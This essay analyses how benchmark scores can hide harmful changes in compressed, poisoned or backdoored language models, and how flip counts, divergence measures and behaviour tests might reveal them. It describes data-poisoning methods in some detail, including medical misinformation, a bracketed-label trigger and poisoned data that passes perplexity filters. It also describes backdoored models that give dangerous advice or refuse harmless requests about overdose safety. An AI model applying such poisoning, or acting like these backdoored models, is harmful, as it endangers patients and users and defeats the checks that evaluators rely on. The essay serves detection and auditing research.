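In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared models with compressed versions, most of which stored their weights at lower precision. Across six compression schemes and seven tests, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original's, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including answers that changed from one wrong option to another would have raised the figure for MMLU by 43%.

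Gains and losses nearly balance, even though a right answer on a four-option question can go wrong in three ways and a wrong answer can be corrected in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the margin, the gap in probability between the model's top two options. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance is more likely to change a wrong answer. One 4-bit compression scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

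These rates bring the gains and losses closer together but don't make them equal. If a model starts with 650 of 1,000 questions right, about 33 of those answers become wrong, and about 46 of its wrong answers change. If half of the 46 become right, accuracy falls by about 1 point. If only a third do, as with random guessing among the other three options, it falls by 1.7 points.

Flips may or may not matter to users. All six compressed versions of Llama-2-70B scored 0.2 to 0.6 points lower than the original on MT-Bench. But all six drops are measured against the same baseline score, and one compressed version of the 13B model gained 0.35 points, which the researchers attributed to grading noise. They also read the replies and found clear mistakes. One prompt describes a red house to the left, a greenhouse to the right and a pink place in front, and asks where the White House is. The 4-bit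 model put it in the middle. The researchers chose these examples by hand, and they describe flips only as a warning sign that may not lead to visible harm.

Later work separates the number of flips from their direction. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write the score of a compressed model as

$$S_{\text{compressed}} = S_{\text{original}} + \frac{V(2g-1)}{N},$$

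where *N* is the number of questions, *V* is the number of flips and *g* is the share of flips that are gains. In the example with 210 flips, *g* is 100/210, and the formula gives a loss of 10 answers in 1,000. A steady score can mean that *V* is small or that *g* is close to a half.

A backdoored model's score can also stay steady while just as many of its answers change between right and wrong. But the explanation for why these changes balance out in compressed models may not apply. Compression disturbs a model more or less at random, while fine-tuning pushes it towards particular answers. Poisoned training could teach a model some things and make it forget others, and the gains and losses need not be equal.

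Fine-tuning on clean data also changes answers, so a flip count, like an accuracy score, should be compared with that of a matched clean control. Backdoor papers usually publish only total scores, although anyone who has run the benchmarks already has the data to count flips.

### What four letters leave out

Suppose the right answer to an MMLU question is C, and the original model gives C a probability of 70% and the other three letters 10% each. After poisoning, the model gives C 0.7%, the other letters 0.1% each, and the remaining 99% to the first word of an insult. The test compares only the probabilities of the four letters, and C is still the most likely of them, so the answer is marked correct. A user who typed the same question would nearly always get the insult.

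This example is extreme, but tone, length, honesty and refusals all appear in what a model writes, and a multiple-choice test measures none of them. Tests of written answers also have gaps, since each covers only certain subjects. PoisonGPT passed a toxicity benchmark while naming the wrong person as the first man on the moon, and the GPT-4o model trained on poisonous fish recipes matched the original on TruthfulQA. Averaging several tests can also hide a change that one of them detects, as with the TruthfulQA shifts in ToxScreen.

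### Medical models that pass their exams

Medicine is a good place to look for this gap because it has standard multiple-choice tests, but patients need good advice. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers about real patients' notes. For each of three tasks, they compared a version trained on clean answers with one trained entirely on poisoned answers. The poisoned answers discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations or recommended unnecessary scans. The type of question triggered the harmful answers, without a secret trigger word.

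The table shows how often each version gave the advice in question on about 200 patient notes. It also shows how many percentage points higher or lower the poisoned version scored than the clean version on three medical benchmarks.

| Advice | Clean version | Poisoned version | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | −3.1 | −3.7 | −2.0 |
| Recommends a dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | −0.6 | −1.3 | −6.5 |
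| Recommends an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | +1.3 | +0.3 | +2.7 |

Benchmark scores fell by 1.4 points on average, and two of the losses are hard to attribute to chance in the choice of questions, so Yang and colleagues are too generous in calling the differences negligible. The 3.7-point loss on MedMCQA is nearly four standard errors and the 6.5-point loss on PubMedQA is about three, even if the two scores compared on each benchmark are treated as independent. Variation between training runs could still explain some of these losses.

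The benchmark scores did change, but much less than the advice. The vaccine model's recommendations fell by 79 points, yet it still scored 78.9% on MedQA, which would not reveal that it was discouraging patients from getting vaccinated.

Alber and colleagues (2025) studied poisoned pretraining data in a *Nature Medicine* article. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency, describes how they planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the dataset was The Pile, and the researchers used a language model to generate 150,000 medical articles in 24 hours. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, a poison rate of 0.001%.

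Harmful content rose by 4.8%. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the harmful answers came in response to adversarial prompts, and scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. As in the GPT-4o experiment, there was no secret trigger, but TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical topics unrelated to the targeted ones.

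The 4.8% figure could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. TechSpot also reports that over 7% of the answers contained incorrect information at the lowest poison rate. If both figures describe the same answers, the rate either roughly tripled from a little over 2%, if the rise was in percentage points, or started at about 6.7%, if it was relative. Detecting the relative rise would take nearly 100,000 prompts per model, compared with about 300 for the larger one. NYU Langone calls the increase in risk significant in an article about the study, so the figure is more likely to be in percentage points.

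Either way, the change is far smaller than in the GPT-4o experiment, as expected with so little poisoned data. It is also harder to find because most of the answers are still fine.

### A backdoor that raises the score

Most attackers try to keep benchmark scores steady. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tried to raise them, reasoning that developers will adopt a dataset that improves their results. They tested two small models on three tasks in five scenarios. Benchmark scores rose in all 30 configurations, and attack success rates ranged from 82% to 100%.

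Most of those gains are weak evidence of the models' ability. In 18 configurations, the developer trains on the benchmark's own test questions or on paraphrases of them. In another six, the attacker adds the same cue to the training and test sets. Only the remaining six use separate training data and an unmodified benchmark. The table gives their scores before and after fine-tuning and the attack success rate, all in per cent.

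| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-3B score | Attack success | Gemma 3 4B score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.3 → 63.6 | 95.8 | 55.5 → 59.1 | 100.0 |
| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | 56.5 → 73.8 | 99.7 | 52.0 → 72.6 | 100.0 |
| FalseReject (over-refusal) | 53.0 → 90.3 | 91.7 | 50.2 → 86.6 | 99.7 |

A developer who adopted the data would see these gains, but they don't measure the effect of the poison because the study has no matched clean control. For MMLU and TweetEval, the baseline is the model before fine-tuning, and for FalseReject it is a model trained on the same number of general examples. The useful part of each training set probably produced the gains. When Wu and colleagues increased the poison rate in this scenario, the gains shrank on all three tasks, because the poison either did damage or replaced good examples. They ran each configuration only once, so the sizes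 of the gains are uncertain.

The MMLU backdoor shows how narrow a benchmark's coverage can be. Changing the option labels from "A." to "(A)" triggers the backdoor, which makes the model choose the first option. A test with the usual labels would show a small improvement. With bracketed labels and right answers spread evenly over the four positions, the score would drop to about 25%.

FalseReject contains harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and a model scores higher if it refuses fewer of them. Its poisoned training set had 12,000 general examples, 1,034 harmless but sensitive requests with helpful answers, and 266 with refusals. The refused requests were all about preventing or recovering from self-harm, or about substance use and reducing the harm from overdoses. After training, Qwen scored 37 points higher but refused 92% of 300 new requests on those two subjects. Despite its much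 higher score, the model would probably not help somebody who asked how to keep a friend safe after an overdose.

The benchmark couldn't detect this because the version used here had no requests about self-harm or overdoses. Including some might not have revealed the backdoor. If 5% of the requests had been on those subjects, Qwen's score would have been about 86% instead of 90%, still far above the baseline. Wu and colleagues did include such requests in the test set in the scenarios where the developer trains on test data, and scores rose by 17 to 22 points.

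The paper doesn't report how often the baseline models refused the 300 requests about self-harm and overdoses. They may already have refused many of those about overdoses, since they scored only 50 to 53% on other sensitive subjects, so some of the 92% refusal rate may predate the backdoor.

We also can't tell whether the FalseReject models lost anything else. The paper's appendix lists GSM8K as a test of general ability and a set of malicious instructions as a test of safety, but gives no results for either. The safety results matter more, because training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests could also make it refuse fewer harmful ones.

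A model can rate a response as more likely than an alternative but rarely write such a response itself. In a separate experiment in the paper, the researchers used preference data to train models to criticise AI whenever the subject came up. After training, Pythia-2.8B gave the critical response a higher probability than the alternative in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, but it wrote a critical response to only 30% of new prompts about AI. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 99.6% and 7%. A test that compares the probabilities of two given texts would greatly overstate how often these models criticise AI.

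The other check, filtering training examples by perplexity, caught none of the poisoned ones. The filter removed the least predictable prompts because poisoned examples were expected to look odd, but the poisoned FalseReject prompts were more predictable than the clean ones, with a median perplexity of 35 compared with 92.

### Which measurements would reveal the change?

| Measurement | Cost | Trusted comparison model | Main gap |
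|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | Running one benchmark on both models and saving the answers | Needed, but its saved answers are enough | Anything outside the benchmark |
| Divergence between next-token distributions | Running the same text through both models, with access to token probabilities | Needed, ideally with the same tokens | Whether the change is good or bad |
| Tests of specific behaviours | Choosing prompts, generating replies and grading them | Needed only to find the cause | Behaviours that nobody thought to test |

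Counting flips takes almost no extra work once somebody has run a benchmark on both models. The count would reveal the 210 changed answers behind the one-point loss, but not the refusals in the FalseReject example, because the test had no questions on those subjects.

Divergence has broader coverage because it needs no questions or marked answers, only text. At each position, the evaluator compares the original model's probabilities *p* for the next token with the altered model's probabilities *q*. The two common measures are

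$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|,$$

where *v* runs over all possible tokens. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that limits drift in RLHF. The second, total variation, is 0 if the models agree completely and 1 if they have no likely tokens in common.

At the start of the 400-token refusal, the drop in probability from 0.95 to 0.05 gives a total variation of at least 0.9 and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least 2.65 nats. Both are very large for a single position, but most reports average over all tokens, which reduces the two values to about 0.002 and 0.007. Among the compressed copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that Nikolić and colleagues tested, those with a divergence of up to 0.064 counted as close to the original. That figure comes from different text, but it suggests that an average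 would hide the lost refusal, as perplexity did. Reporting the first few tokens of each reply separately, or the largest divergence in each reply, would fix this.

The average Kullback–Leibler divergence is also hard to convert into a number of changed tokens. An average of 0.007 over 400 tokens could come from one token that changed completely, or from small shifts everywhere that change the most likely token at around 20 positions. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that total variation is easier to interpret. In 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, the share of positions where the most likely token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation. When Felicio compared pairs of compression methods across different models and texts, the method that changed more tokens had the lower Kullback–Leibler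 divergence in 11% of cases and the lower total variation in 1%.

That ratio may not hold for backdoors. It depends on disturbances pushing the top two tokens together about as often as they push them apart, but an attacker pushes certain tokens on purpose. Mathematically, the same total variation could change several times more tokens than Felicio found in practice.

Nikolić and colleagues found that divergence tracked how many answers changed but not whether they got better or worse, so a large divergence isn't necessarily bad. Across all 28 versions of Qwen, higher divergence went with lower benchmark scores (rank correlation −0.72), but among the 17 versions closest to the original, the correlation was zero. A lightly poisoned model would probably be that close to the original, so a developer couldn't use divergence to estimate how much quality it had lost.

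Comparing the two models' token probabilities takes modest computing power, because the models only read text instead of writing replies. An evaluator also doesn't need to store the whole distribution. Felicio kept only the probabilities of the 64 most likely tokens and a total for the rest, which changed the results by less than 1%. Access is a bigger obstacle, since the evaluator needs token probabilities from both models.

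The other obstacle is that the comparison requires a trusted model. If a poisoned model is a fine-tuned copy of a well-known one, an auditor can compare it with the original, but legitimate training also causes flips and divergence. In the FalseReject example, the two models would disagree about hundreds of sensitive requests, mostly because the new one had improved. A model trained from scratch on poisoned text, like those in the *Nature Medicine* study, may have no clean version to compare it with.

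Tests of specific behaviours can find a harmful payload without comparing the model to the original. If a model tells patients to avoid vaccines, the advice is bad whatever the original model said. Such a test can also be small when the change is large. The clean GPT-4o model recommended vaccines for nearly every patient and the poisoned one for about a fifth of them, so ten patient notes would usually be enough to distinguish the two models. Detecting a one-point loss on a medical exam takes thousands of questions.

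To tell whether someone tampered with a model, an auditor still has to compare it with another version. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the unmodified Llama-2-70B recommended a vaccine for only 8% of patients, fewer than the poisoned GPT-4o did. Fine-tuning it on clean answers raised the figure to 87%, and fine-tuning it on poisoned answers lowered it to 2%. An auditor who saw only the 8% might wrongly suspect that the unmodified model had been poisoned.

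A trusted source of facts can sometimes replace a trusted model. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that benchmark scores can't be the main safety signal and recommends checking outputs against biomedical knowledge bases. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that a filter of this kind, built by Alber and colleagues, caught 91.9% of harmful outputs, though about a fifth of its alarms were false. This method works for claims about drugs and vaccines, but it can't check a reply's tone or whether the model should have refused a request, because no database covers those.

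An auditor can look for unusual refusals by comparing a single model's refusal rates across subjects. The poisoned Qwen answered most harmless requests on sensitive subjects but refused 92% of the harmless requests about self-harm and overdoses, a difference that would stand out. Ordinary models may also be more cautious about those subjects, so the gap would justify investigating but wouldn't prove that there was a backdoor. The auditor also has to include the right subjects, with enough requests on each. A hundred requests spread evenly over 20 subjects would give only five on each, enough to notice a refusal rate of 92% but not a rise from 10% to 20%.
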